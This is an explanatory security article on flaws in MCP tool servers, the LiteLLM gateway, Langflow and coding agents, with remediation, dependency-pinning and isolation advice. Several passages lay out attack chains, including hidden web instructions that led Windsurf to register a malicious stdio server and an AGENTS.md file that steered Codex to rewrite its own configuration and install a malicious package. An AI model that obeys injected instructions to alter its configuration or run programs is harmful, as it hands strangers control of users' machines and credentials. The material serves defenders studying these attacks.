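The "dangerous mode" setting seems the most useful of these for an SDK. A developer who has to write `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True` learns what the code does, and a reviewer can search for it. The setting doesn't check anything, because the SDK cannot determine whether a string came from the developer or from a stranger. Existing applications would break until their developers added the setting, and many would no doubt add it without changing anything else.

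None of the four would have "instantly protected millions of downstream users", as OX Security puts it, because applications would first have to adopt the new SDK. A reader who develops agent software also objected in the comments at Tom's Hardware that an attacker who controls both the launch command and the program can use an approved command and put the malicious code in the program.

Anthropic is right about a configuration that a user writes for their own machine. OX Security has the better case on warnings, because a developer building a shared web application can easily miss that the same few fields let strangers run programs on the company's server. The application can refuse stdio configurations from ordinary users without waiting for a new SDK, as long as the server, and not just the web form, enforces the rule.

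### From a test request to a command in LiteLLM

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, had such a rule but applied it in only one place. Companies use LiteLLM to call models from different providers, so it typically holds their keys for those providers. It can also connect to tool servers. OX Security found that users could run commands by adding a stdio server (CVE-2026-30623). A related flaw, CVE-2026-42271, let users run commands without adding a server.

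Before saving a new server, a user could test it through either of two addresses, `/mcp-rest/test/connection` and `/mcp-rest/test/tools/list`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) reproduces LiteLLM's advisory, which sets out how a test became a command. If Bob had an ordinary key for the gateway, the sequence would be as follows:

1. Bob sends a test request with a complete stdio configuration, including `command`, `args` and `env`.
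2. The gateway checks that his key is valid. It does not check his role.
3. To make the connection, the gateway starts the program on its own machine, with the rights of the gateway process.
4. The gateway tries to open an MCP connection. If the program is not a tool server, the test fails, but the program has already run.

Bob's program can then read whatever the gateway process can, which probably includes the keys for the model providers. This works without the gateway saving the configuration, so an administrator who checked the list of saved servers would have no reason to notice the attack.

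LiteLLM already required an administrator's role to save a server. Testing a stdio server starts it, so the test needed the same protection, though the developers may have thought it harmless because it leaves the settings unchanged. Version 1.83.7 added the missing check. Companies that could not upgrade immediately could block both addresses at a proxy in front of the gateway, according to Safety's *LiteLLM* (2026), another copy of the advisory.

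OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) lists versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7 as vulnerable and gives the flaw a score of 8.7. The fix left the launch mechanism in place, so anyone who steals an administrator's key can presumably still start programs on the gateway's machine.

#### What the Host header flaw added

Bob needed a valid key, but a second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, could remove that requirement. The flaw is in Starlette, which LiteLLM's web framework, FastAPI, uses to match requests to functions.

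A web request contains the requested path and, in a separate `Host` header, the name of the site. Starlette joined the two into a full address, and LiteLLM's key check took the path from that address. FastAPI instead used the path in the original request to choose which function to run. SecWest's *BadHost* explains that a single character in the `Host` header was enough to change the path read from the joined address. The key check could then evaluate one route while FastAPI ran another.

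This is a parser differential, like the mismatch between the tools named in the header and body. On a vulnerable LiteLLM gateway, the key check could match a request to a route that needs no key while FastAPI ran the connection test. Someone without an account could then submit the stdio configuration. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the US agency CISA warned that attackers could combine the two flaws.

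SecWest argues that the Starlette flaw's score of 6.5 understates the danger to programs built on Starlette. The score is defensible for Starlette alone, where the flaw only causes it to report a wrong address. The harm depends on what the skipped check was protecting, and in LiteLLM it protected a function that starts programs.

The combination did not work everywhere. LiteLLM's advisory on its own exposure, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-49468* (2026) reproduces under a separate number, states that most deployments are not affected. Many companies put a content delivery network or web firewall in front of the gateway, and these services usually reject or correct a malformed `Host` header. They protect the gateway only from requests that pass through them, so an attacker on the office network may be able to connect to it directly.

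LiteLLM 1.83.7 closed the tests to ordinary users but still had the header flaw, which version 1.84.0 fixed. LiteLLM recommends the latest release because several later updates made path handling stricter. Starlette 1.0.1 addresses the cause. Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* explains that it checks whether the `Host` header is a properly formed name and, if not, uses the server's own address. An application can also avoid this kind of fault by basing its permission check on the route the framework selected.

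### Configurations that arrive with a repository

On a developer's laptop, an attacker may not need to send a request. Many coding assistants read settings from the project they are working on, so that everyone on a team gets the same tools. If these settings can define a stdio server, anyone who can change the repository can choose a program for the assistant to start.

Check Point Research found that Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, started tool servers listed in a repository without asking the developer. A file of environment variables in the repository pointed Codex to a configuration folder in the same repository, and the servers listed there started as soon as the developer ran Codex. In Claude Code, a flaw known as CVE-2025-59536 let a repository's settings override the prompt for user approval of the repository's tool servers.

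How well a permission prompt protects users depends on what they are asked to approve. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex loads a project's configuration only if the user trusts the project. But PromptArmor, which studies the security of AI products, points out that users must normally grant this trust to open Codex in a new folder. Someone who only wants to inspect a job applicant's code with Codex therefore has to approve any program that the project's configuration starts.

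A user's approval can also cover files that the user never saw. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, describes how Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI remember that a user trusted a folder and extend that trust to every later change, whoever makes it. Suppose Alice approves a repository in March, when it has no tool servers. In April, an attacker who has stolen her colleague's account adds one. When Alice downloads the latest changes and starts her assistant, the new program runs without another prompt. Mindgard reported this to all three vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports.

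Cursor had a closely related flaw, which was assigned CVE-2025-54136. Forkast describes attackers committing a harmless MCP configuration, waiting for a developer to approve it, and then replacing it with a malicious one. The vendors, by contrast, treated trust in whole folders as intended behavior. The difference is small to Alice, since in both cases she never approved the program that runs.

The vendors have some reason not to ask for approval again after every change. Code in an active repository changes many times a day, and people who see constant prompts stop reading them. The client could instead store a fingerprint of the server configuration at approval and ask again only when the configuration changes. That would have caught the swap in Cursor. It would miss an attack that changes the script but leaves the configuration as `python issue_server.py`, so the fingerprint also has to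 cover any launched file that is in the repository. Running the server in a sandbox limits the harm from changes that the fingerprint misses.

### Configurations that an agent writes for itself

A coding assistant that can edit files can often edit its own configuration, so an attacker needs only to get the right instructions into text the model reads. OX Security demonstrated this on Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615). The victim visited the attacker's site and copied a prompt that seemed legitimate. When Windsurf fetched the site, it received different content from what the victim had seen, with hidden instructions. Windsurf followed them by adding a stdio server to its configuration without showing the victim the change, and immediately started the server's program.

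OX Security calls this attack "zero-click", which is an overstatement because the victim has to copy a prompt from the attacker's site. Its key findings list Cursor alongside Windsurf, but according to the advisory, Windsurf was the only assistant that changed the file without any approval. Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot asked for approval at least once, so their vendors did not accept the reports as vulnerabilities. A user who approves an edit without seeing its contents has not really agreed to run a program, so approval requests would be much more useful if they showed the exact command.

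#### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attempt to reach an agent's configuration on a customer's computer. The company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing `function-color`, a known malicious package. The agent was following instructions in an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder.

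`AGENTS.md` is a plain text file in which developers give coding agents standing instructions, such as how to run a project's tests. Codex reads the file when it starts in a folder and treats it as guidance from the user. A website can save a file to Downloads without a click, and can choose the file's name and contents. Operating systems warn people before they run a downloaded program, but they don't do this for text files.

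The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, ran the attacker's original file against Codex in an isolated virtual machine. The sequence began with a visit to a web page that the researchers controlled:

1. The page saved `AGENTS.md` to the Downloads folder.
2. The user started Codex in that folder, and Codex read the file.
3. Following the instructions, the agent rewrote its own configuration.
4. The changed configuration led to the malicious package, which ran on the machine.

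The third step matters most for tool servers, because an agent that will edit its configuration on a stranger's instructions can be told to register a malicious stdio server, which the host will start like any other. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. They found that the changed configuration could make an agent hand over its login token, which would let the attacker take over the user's account without running malware.

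The test shows that the whole attack can work. However, David (2026) stresses in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security could not determine how the customer's file arrived, and that it stopped the agent before any code ran. A website may have planted the file, but the user could also have downloaded it inside an archive or received it from another program. The malicious file and the agent following its instructions are therefore documented on a real machine, but delivery by a website is documented only in the laboratory.

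The number of people at risk is also uncertain. Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks, reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside Downloads. But in a box for security leaders at the top of the same post, it says that half of companies have employees who use coding agents at all. The second group should be larger, so at least one description is probably imprecise. The attack depends on employees starting agents in Downloads, and neither description gives the share who do.

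OpenAI and Anthropic could make their agents safer, though Forever Security argues that they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instructions in its folder is working as intended. Browsers usually mark downloaded files as coming from the internet, which lets the operating system warn about downloaded programs. An agent could check an instruction file for the same mark and ask the user before following it. It could also refuse to change its own configuration unless the user confirms the exact command in a prompt that the model cannot answer. Until agents do this, David advises against starting one in Downloads or any other folder whose contents the user does not control.

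## How flaws are patched and credentials replaced

In version 1.83.7, LiteLLM's developers stopped ordinary users from running commands through the connection test, but the fix protects a gateway only after somebody installs it. It also does not invalidate keys an attacker has already copied.

Most repairs begin when a researcher privately reports a flaw to the maintainers. They write and release a fix, and an advisory with a CVE number follows. The secrecy gives users a chance to upgrade before attackers know what to look for. That chance is small with open-source software, because anyone can read the fix as soon as it enters the public code. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that attackers often use such fixes to develop attacks before the flaw has a CVE number.

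### From a fixed release to a running program

Installing a new release of a gateway such as LiteLLM changes the files on disk, but the gateway keeps running the old code from memory until it restarts. If the gateway runs in a container (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run), a restart is not enough, because the container starts again from the old image. The administrator has to create a new container from the fixed image and then check which version is answering requests.

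The company may have other copies of LiteLLM, because developers can build it into their products as a library, and each product keeps the version its developers chose. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) therefore advises companies to confirm that applications that depend on LiteLLM don't keep it at a vulnerable release. OpenCode was similarly vulnerable because its developers still used an old release of the `open` package. Some upgrades also need a new setting, such as the `issuer` entry in the Python SDK, before they protect anyone.

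Severity scores are an imperfect guide to which upgrades to install first. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) describes a dispute over CVE-2026-59821, which let a LiteLLM administrator run code with full control of the gateway's container. LiteLLM scored the flaw 2.1 because the attacker needs a highly privileged account. That score is reasonable for a well-run gateway, but some gateways gave administrator rights to anyone who connected.

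### LiteLLM's authentication bypass

CVE-2026-59822 let strangers use LiteLLM's tool servers without an account. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) explains that LiteLLM checked callers of its MCP gateway separately from callers of its models. The MCP check accepted either a LiteLLM key or an OAuth token for an outside service such as GitHub, which the gateway would pass on to that service. When a token failed the key check, the gateway treated it as a possible OAuth token and accepted the request under an empty identity, even if the token was a single random character.

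The stranger could then call any tool available to the empty identity, with any arguments. LiteLLM has a setting, `allow_all_keys`, that opens a tool server to every user, and its documentation recommends it for internal knowledge bases and calendars. If Alice's administrator had turned on this setting for the database server, the stranger could have run queries under the company's stored password without seeing it.

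Version 1.84.0 fixed the flaw. According to the security company Corgea, the gateway no longer falls back on the empty identity if the target server uses an API key or another method besides OAuth, or if the gateway can't identify the target. If a request goes to several servers, the fallback is allowed only if all of them use OAuth. A nonsense token can presumably still reach an OAuth server, which then has to reject it.

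The official CVE record appeared on 8 July 2026. Wiz saw attackers use the flaw against its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, but did not give a date for the first attempt. eSecurity Planet reported Wiz's 90 days of observations on 2 September, so they began by early June, and some of the attacks may have come before the CVE record.

Also on 2 September, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which lists flaws that attackers have used, and gave US federal agencies until 16 September to act. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette among the seven additions. An agency that waited for the deadline would have left its gateway vulnerable for ten weeks after the CVE record appeared. Inclusion in the catalog is good evidence that a flaw is urgent, but unlisted flaws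 may be urgent too.

#### The example key

In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted `sk-1234`, the example administrator key in LiteLLM's setup guide. According to The Hacker News, 191 of the 294 had no key set and would have accepted any key. The other 103 still used the example key.

Upgrading helps only the gateways that have no key. Since version 1.82.0, LiteLLM no longer treats every caller to such a gateway as an administrator. The 103 gateways with the example key would keep accepting it after any upgrade until somebody changed it, which requires no new software.

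The 9.6% figure is for gateways that anyone on the internet could reach in February, and nobody has a current figure. Wiz found more than 85,000 addresses in August, but most seemed to be honeypots or test systems, so the two scans are not comparable.

#### Which LiteLLM release is safe

A company that upgraded once and stopped would have missed later fixes:

| LiteLLM release | What it fixed |
|---|---|
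| 1.82.0 | Administrator rights for everyone when no key exists, and CVE-2026-59821 |
| 1.83.7 | Commands run by ordinary users through the connection test |
| 1.84.0 | The authentication bypass and the `Host` header flaw |
| 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5 | File reading without an account (CVE-2026-145672) |

The last of these became public on 6 December, and OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026) rates it critical. Version 1.84.0, which was the right version to use in September, is therefore no longer safe. LiteLLM patched four release series, so most users can get the fix without adopting the newest features.

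### Keys that outlive the fix

After a broker is fixed, a copied token still works at the services behind the broker until it expires or somebody revokes it. Tokens copied from a leaked file likewise keep working after an administrator deletes the file, as LiteLLM's developers found.

According to the project's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file on 27 May 2026 that contained the master key to an internal system for running agents. The team noticed quickly, removed the file from public view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

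On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used that key to enter the system and take a GitHub token. The system needed the token only to propose code changes, but the token belonged to the account that owned LiteLLM's GitHub organization, and nobody had limited the token's permissions. The attacker used it to collect tokens from two engineers and several internal systems.

On 21 October, the attacker used LiteLLM's release system to publish a malicious version, 1.107.0. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week to get bug fixes out faster. Any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

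The malicious version stole credentials from the machines that installed it. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), an article on a German site about AI, reports that the code ran whenever any Python program started, not only LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers, environment variables, and the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. It also installed a backdoor, a hidden way for the attacker to get back in.

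The Python package index, PyPI, blocked version 1.107.0 after less than two hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz figures showing that people and automated systems had downloaded it about 49,000 times by then. The number of affected companies is unknown, since one company can download a package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. A company that removed the version the next morning but kept its old keys would have acted too late to prevent such use.

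### The order of the response

Suppose the administrator at Alice's company learns that the gateway has run a vulnerable release for months. The work is best done in this order:

1. Contain access. The administrator blocks connections to the gateway, saves its logs and, if possible, a copy of its memory, and disables any key that somebody is already misusing.
2. Upgrade. The administrator installs the fixed release, restarts the gateway and checks the version. If an intruder may have run commands, this should happen on a newly built machine, because a new release does not remove a backdoor.
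3. Replace keys. The administrator creates new credentials, gives them to the gateway and revokes the old ones at each service.
4. Review logs. The administrator looks for unfamiliar use of the old keys, back to the day the company first installed a vulnerable release.

If the company replaced the keys before upgrading the gateway, an intruder could use the same flaw to steal the new ones. Reading the logs first would leave the gateway vulnerable in the meantime.

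A company sometimes has to revoke a token before it can safely replace it. Blocking the gateway doesn't stop a thief who uses the repository token from another machine. If there are signs of that, the company should revoke the token immediately, even though the assistant won't be able to reach the repositories until the gateway is safe again.

Operators have to save evidence before the restart. In attacks that exploited LiteLLM's command execution flaw, Wiz saw a cryptocurrency miner running in memory after the attackers had deleted its files, so a restart could have removed most of the traces.

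#### Which keys to replace

Whether the company should replace its credentials depends on what the flaw exposed. The authentication bypass let a stranger use the credentials but not normally read them. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) explains that the bypass gave access to tool servers but not to administrator functions. If the logs are complete and show no strange calls, the company could reasonably keep its repository token. Keeping the token is riskier if a tool could open files on the gateway's machine.

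After remote code execution, the company should assume that the intruder has every secret the gateway held. Wiz saw attackers query LiteLLM's running process for the master key, which was not in any file on the machine. The company has to replace the gateway's administrator key, any keys used to sign tokens or encrypt stored data, the repository token and the database password. It should start with the administrator and signing keys, because anyone who holds them can create new access. Users may also have to sign in again, since the gateway may have stored their refresh tokens.

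LiteLLM went further in October. Wang reports that the team stopped releases, removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organization, and began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier. These steps were disruptive, but the team had just seen how much harm one missed key could cause.

For the last step, the administrator needs the logs of the repository service and the database as well as the gateway's own, because a thief who uses a copied token outside the gateway leaves no entry in the gateway's log. Attackers may also delete records. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how the October attacker deleted the records of the jobs that had stolen the engineers' tokens, minutes after they ran. Logs are more useful if the gateway sends them to a separate system that the gateway's administrators can't alter.

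### Langflow's incomplete repair

A company can follow every step and still be exposed if the fix is incomplete. Langflow, one of the workflow tools that OX Security examined, had automatic sign-in on by default. Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) explains that this feature gave strangers long-lived tokens with administrator rights. The CVE record appeared on 17 July 2026, and Intruder lists two remedies, upgrading to version 1.10.1 or turning off automatic sign-in.

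Attackers combined this flaw with another that let them run Python code. By 6 August, CISA had added the combination, CVE-2026-9198, to its catalog, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026).

IBM, which publishes Langflow, disclosed on 28 October that earlier fixes had left the original attack route open, a flaw now tracked as CVE-2026-93680. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that the fixes shortened the life of the tokens, but Langflow still gave an administrator session to anyone who requested one. A shorter life limits the use of a stolen token, but it hardly hinders an attacker who can request a new one whenever the old one expires.

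The same bulletin disclosed CVE-2026-110186, which let an attacker use the administrator session to execute code remotely through MCP. The attacker could list the tools in Langflow's MCP interface, some of which create and run workflows. Workflows can include Python components, so the attacker could use these tools to add their own code and run it on the server. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) gives both flaws a score of 9.8.

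| Flaw | Disclosed in 2026 | Versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator session for anyone (CVE-2026-9103) | 17 July | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | 1.10.1, incompletely |
| The same route after the first repair (CVE-2026-93680) | 28 October | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 1.13.0 |
| Code execution through MCP tools (CVE-2026-110186) | 28 October | 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 | 1.13.0 |
| Confusion between users' and workflows' storage (CVE-2026-127067) | 3 December | 1.0.0 to 1.13.0 | 1.13.1 |

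An administrator who upgraded to 1.10.1 in July was therefore still exposed in October. Turning off automatic sign-in instead would probably have given better protection, although IBM's October bulletin lists no workaround. Version 1.13.0 turns automatic sign-in off by default.

Trent warns that, because of that change, upgrading can lock out administrators who relied on automatic sign-in unless they first prepare their accounts for passwords. They also need to back up the database, the uploaded files and the secret key.

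As of early November, nobody had publicly confirmed attacks through the two October flaws. However, a module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, could already open an MCP session on a vulnerable server and list its tools without a password. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) covers the December flaw, which an attacker needs an account to exploit. Because of this flaw, version 1.13.0 also needs replacing.

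Developers can catch incomplete fixes by testing both the reported attack and the rule that the flaw broke. For Langflow, the rule is that a request without credentials must never receive an administrator session. A test of that rule would have failed no matter how short the token's lifetime was.

### Pinned servers that still changed

The malicious LiteLLM release reached people who were trying to stay up to date. Version pinning guards against this by naming one exact release in the configuration, so new releases aren't installed automatically. But pinning a tool server does not necessarily pin the other packages it depends on.

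*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by James Lagermann of the security company Corelight. In the company's lab, a tool server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library, the library for handling signed tokens and the MCP SDK. Nobody had changed the configuration, and the server's own version number stayed the same.

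The assistants started their servers with `uvx`, a launcher that downloads and runs a Python package. A simplified example shows how a pin can leave the rest open:

```text
issue-server==2.4.1
    requires web-client>=3.0
    requires token-library>=1.8
```

The first line pins the server to version 2.4.1. The other two accept the stated version or any later one, so the launcher chooses a release again whenever it rebuilds the server's environment. One server started 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a saved environment, but the launcher had still built 19 versions of the environment from the same release.

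If an attacker had controlled one of those packages during an update, the attacker's code would have run with the server's access. The tool servers on this workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Corelight's tests recorded ordinary updates and no attack.

Corelight then looked at 35 servers from two vendors' catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry at each launch, installation or image build. Corelight chose this small sample itself, so the share may differ elsewhere. Lagermann says every administrator he has asked used at least one such server, which suggests the problem is common, though this evidence is anecdotal.

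#### Lock files and container digests

A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, often with a hash of each file:

```text
web-client==3.2.1
    --hash=sha256:[fingerprint of the file]
```

If an attacker replaces the file, its hash changes, and an installer that uses the lock file will reject it. One server in Corelight's lab came with a lock file containing hashes, but `uvx` did not use it.

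Corelight next froze five servers. It installed each one once from a lock file, started the installed copy directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

A container image can freeze more, since it also includes the system libraries. But administrators often choose an image by its tag, a label such as `latest` that the publisher can move. During the October attack, the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` on LiteLLM's Docker Hub page all led to malicious images. Trent recommends choosing an image by its digest, a hash of its contents:

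```text
registry.example.com/gateway@sha256:[64 hexadecimal characters]
```

A changed image has a different digest, so this line always refers to the same image. The program inside the image can still download new code when it starts, unless its developers or the company's network prevent it.

Neither hashes nor signatures show that code is safe. KIberblick notes that LiteLLM's official release system built and signed the malicious version, so a company that locked version 1.107.0 on 21 October would have preserved the malware exactly.

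Frozen software also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched that day. Lagermann's team checks its own servers for known flaws every night and updates any affected server the next morning.

It makes sense to wait a few days before installing routine updates, which would have been long enough to avoid version 1.107.0. But for a flaw like the LiteLLM bypass, waiting is more dangerous than upgrading. In that case, the company can take the smallest release that contains the fix, test it and write a new lock file.

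### 253 flaws in 118 servers

How often flaws need patching and credentials need replacing depends on how many flaws remain in tool servers. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested 273 open-source servers and verified 253 flaws in 118 of them (43%).

The researchers used fuzzing, in which software sends a program many altered inputs and checks for failures. Ordinary fuzzing looks mainly for crashes, but a tool can expose a private file without crashing. Their software, ToFu, therefore starts from the tool's description. If an argument is supposed to name a file in the user's workspace, ToFu submits paths outside the workspace and records which files the tool opens.

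A language model reads each description, selects suitable checks from a set of 74 and writes the first test inputs. The checks, rather than the model, determine whether a tool has failed. ToFu spent 60 seconds on each tool and reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers reviewed these by hand, rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates.

| What the tool did wrong | Verified flaws |
|---|---|
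| Returned the caller's text without making it safe to display | 115 |
| Opened files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Let callers insert false entries in a log | 58 |
| Sent requests to forbidden addresses | 7 |
| Sent out data it should have kept | 5 |
| Ran operating system commands supplied by the caller | 3 |
| Left a temporary file behind | 1 |

The unsafe text and false log entries make up 173 of the flaws (68%) and usually do less direct harm than the others. The 64 file flaws matter most for credentials, because a tool that opens any file may open the file that stores its keys. Only three flaws let a caller run commands.

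The 43% applies only to servers the researchers could run. They started with 13,875 records in a public collection and kept Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten stars on GitHub. They managed to install 482 servers, but many dropped out because they needed credentials or an outside service. The sample therefore leaves out many credential brokers, and the rate among brokers could be higher or lower. Testing each tool for a minute probably also missed some flaws in the servers that did run.

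These flaws are harder to eliminate than a flaw in a shared SDK because they are in the code of individual tools. The maintainers of 118 projects each have to write their own fixes, and every user of each project has to install them. Automated scanners can help find such flaws, but they also add to the maintainers' work because someone has to check which warnings are real. When Ananto and colleagues ran five other scanners on the same 273 servers, 206 servers drew a warning from at least one of the six scanners.

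## How isolation limits the damage

Ananto and colleagues found flaws in 118 separate projects, and many users will run a server from one of those projects before its maintainers have fixed it. Alice's company therefore has to assume that an attacker will eventually control one of its tool servers, and it has to limit what that server can reach.

Isolation can limit the damage by separating the tool server from its machine, the agent from the secret, the users of a shared broker from one another, and the server from the network. Each of these four boundaries can fail independently, so a strong virtual machine is little help if the server inside it holds the company's keys.

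### Between the tool server and its machine

Without isolation, a stdio server on Alice's gateway can read the repository token and the database password, even if it only converts dates.

The operating system gives a program in a container its own set of files, processes and network connections and hides the rest of the machine. The program still shares the machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, which opens files and sends data for every program, so a flaw in the kernel can let an attacker out of the container.

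A system-call filter reduces that risk. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, and the filter blocks the kinds of request that the server never needs, such as loading a driver. Linux's standard filter, seccomp, can't read text in the server's memory, including file names. It can stop the server from opening any files, but it can't allow one file and forbid another, so the container's settings have to control which files the server can open.

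A virtual machine gives the program a separate kernel. To reach the host, an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to find a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine, which exposes much less to attack than a kernel does. Some platforms use microVMs, stripped-down virtual machines that start in a fraction of a second.

None of these measures protects what the administrator puts inside the container. If the administrator shares a folder with the container, the tool server can read it. If the container can reach Docker's control socket, the server can start other containers with access to the whole machine. Credentials inside the container are exposed too. Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* describes a community-built server for the code platform GitLab, with more than 200,000 downloads. One of its tools could open any file, and its web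 transport did not authenticate callers, so in the default Docker setup a stranger could read the server's environment variables, which included a GitLab access token. The container may have kept the stranger out of the rest of the machine, but it did not protect the token stored inside it with the flawed tool.

#### How BeyondTrust reached an agent's AWS credentials

A microVM has the same limitation. Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, includes a Code Interpreter that runs code for an agent inside a microVM. The customer can attach an execution role, a set of permissions in the customer's AWS account. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that AWS supplies temporary credentials for this role at an internal address, and that any code in the microVM can read them. Server-side request forgery attacks often target this address.

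In September 2026, BeyondTrust, a company that sells access-management software, showed that an attacker could get there with the name of a software package. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, describes the flaw in `install_packages()`, a function in AgentCore's Python SDK that adds libraries to the sandbox. The attack went as follows:

1. An application passed the function a package name from an untrusted source, such as a dependency file in a stranger's repository.
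2. The SDK checked the name and placed it in an installation command.
3. The Code Interpreter gave the command to a shell, which treated part of the name as a further command and ran it.
4. That command read the role's temporary credentials.

*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) reports that the SDK's original check blocked five special characters but not the line break, which also separates commands. In version 1.6.1, AWS replaced the check with a pattern that package names had to match. The pattern allowed almost anything inside square brackets, where Python's installer expects a package's optional extras, so BeyondTrust researcher Sergio Garcia put a command there. Version 1.18.1 tightened the pattern and quoted each name so that the shell reads it as plain text. Quoting addresses the cause because it doesn't depend on AWS having listed every dangerous character.

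AWS treated both flaws as vulnerabilities and gave each a CVSS score of 7.3. In *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), its June bulletin on the original check, AWS stresses that installer options hidden in a package name could make the sandbox download packages from an attacker's server or reveal its files, which is a different danger from the one Smith describes. In *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), the July bulletin on the bracket flaw, AWS tells customers who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the function. The July bulletin lists every version before 1.18.1 as affected, whereas Smith's range starts at 1.6.1, but the remedy is the same.

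The microVM's isolation held, and BeyondTrust did not reach AWS's underlying machine or another customer's sandbox. But the credential was inside the microVM, where an attacker could access it. Stealing it required untrusted input to the function, a vulnerable SDK, and an execution role attached to the Code Interpreter. The customer controls the last of these. Without a role, the sandbox has no AWS credentials to steal, even if the SDK has another flaw. If the code needs AWS, the role should grant only the permissions that code uses.

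Two other parts of AgentCore run the agents themselves and require a role. BeyondTrust found that a single AWS permission lets its holder run commands as an administrator inside the agents' microVMs, bypassing the model and its safety rules. The attacker needs an AWS identity with that permission, so the danger comes from insiders and stolen accounts. But AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes the permission, and AWS's audit log does not record its use by default.

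### Between the agent and the secret

Credential injection keeps the secret out of the sandbox. The broker runs elsewhere and adds the credential to a request after the request leaves the agent's machine.

Suppose Alice's assistant needs the open bugs in the billing code. Its sandbox contains a short-lived token that works only at the broker. The broker has this rule for the repository token, in a simplified format:

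```json
{
  "credential": "repository-token",
  "callers": ["alice-assistant"],
  "destination": "https://repos.example.com",
  "actions": ["GET /repos/billing/issues"],
  "follow_redirects": false
}
```

The request then passes through these steps:

1. The assistant sends the broker a request for `/repos/billing/issues` at `repos.example.com`, with its own broker token and no repository token.
2. The broker verifies the broker token and finds that the caller is Alice's assistant.
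3. It compares the destination with the one in the rule, including the `https` at the start, which prevents the credential from crossing the network unencrypted.
4. It checks the action. Reading the list of bugs is allowed, and deleting the repository is not.
5. It removes the broker token, adds the repository token and sends the request over a connection that it opened itself.
6. It examines the response, removes anything that contains the credential, and returns the rest to the assistant.

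An attacker who controls the sandbox can't copy the repository token, because the token never enters it. The attacker can still make any request the rule permits, as they could through prompt injection.

Encryption complicates the fifth step. Web traffic is normally encrypted between a program and the service it calls, so a broker in the middle can't add a header. The assistant can avoid this by calling the broker at the broker's own address, as in this example. Alternatively, the administrator can install a certificate in the sandbox that makes it accept the broker in place of any outside service. The certificate's private key then needs as much protection as the credentials, because a thief could use it to impersonate any website to the sandbox.

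#### A loose destination rule

A developer might write the destination check as "any host that ends in `example.com`", to cover several of the company's services at once. All of these hosts pass:

```text
repos.example.com      the repository service
status.example.com     a status page run by an outside company
notexample.com         a domain that anyone could register
```

If an attacker registers `notexample.com` and an injected instruction sends the assistant there, the broker delivers the repository token to the attacker. Requiring a dot before `example.com` excludes that domain, but the broker still sends the token to the outside company. A rule that searches the whole address for `repos.example.com` is even weaker, because an attacker can put that text in the path of an address on any site.

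The broker should compare the complete host name with the stored one and connect to exactly the host it compared. If separate pieces of code read the address for the check and for the connection, they may get different hosts, just as the header and body of a tool call can differ. The broker also has to verify the service's certificate, in case someone has tampered with the DNS answer. It should either check a redirect as it would a new request or refuse it, as the rule for Alice's assistant requires.

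#### An echoed header

Even when the broker sends a credential only to the right service, the response can expose it to the assistant. Some services have a diagnostic page that displays the request it received, including the headers. If the assistant requests that page through the broker, the broker adds the token to the request, and the page returns it in the body of the response. An error message can also include the token.

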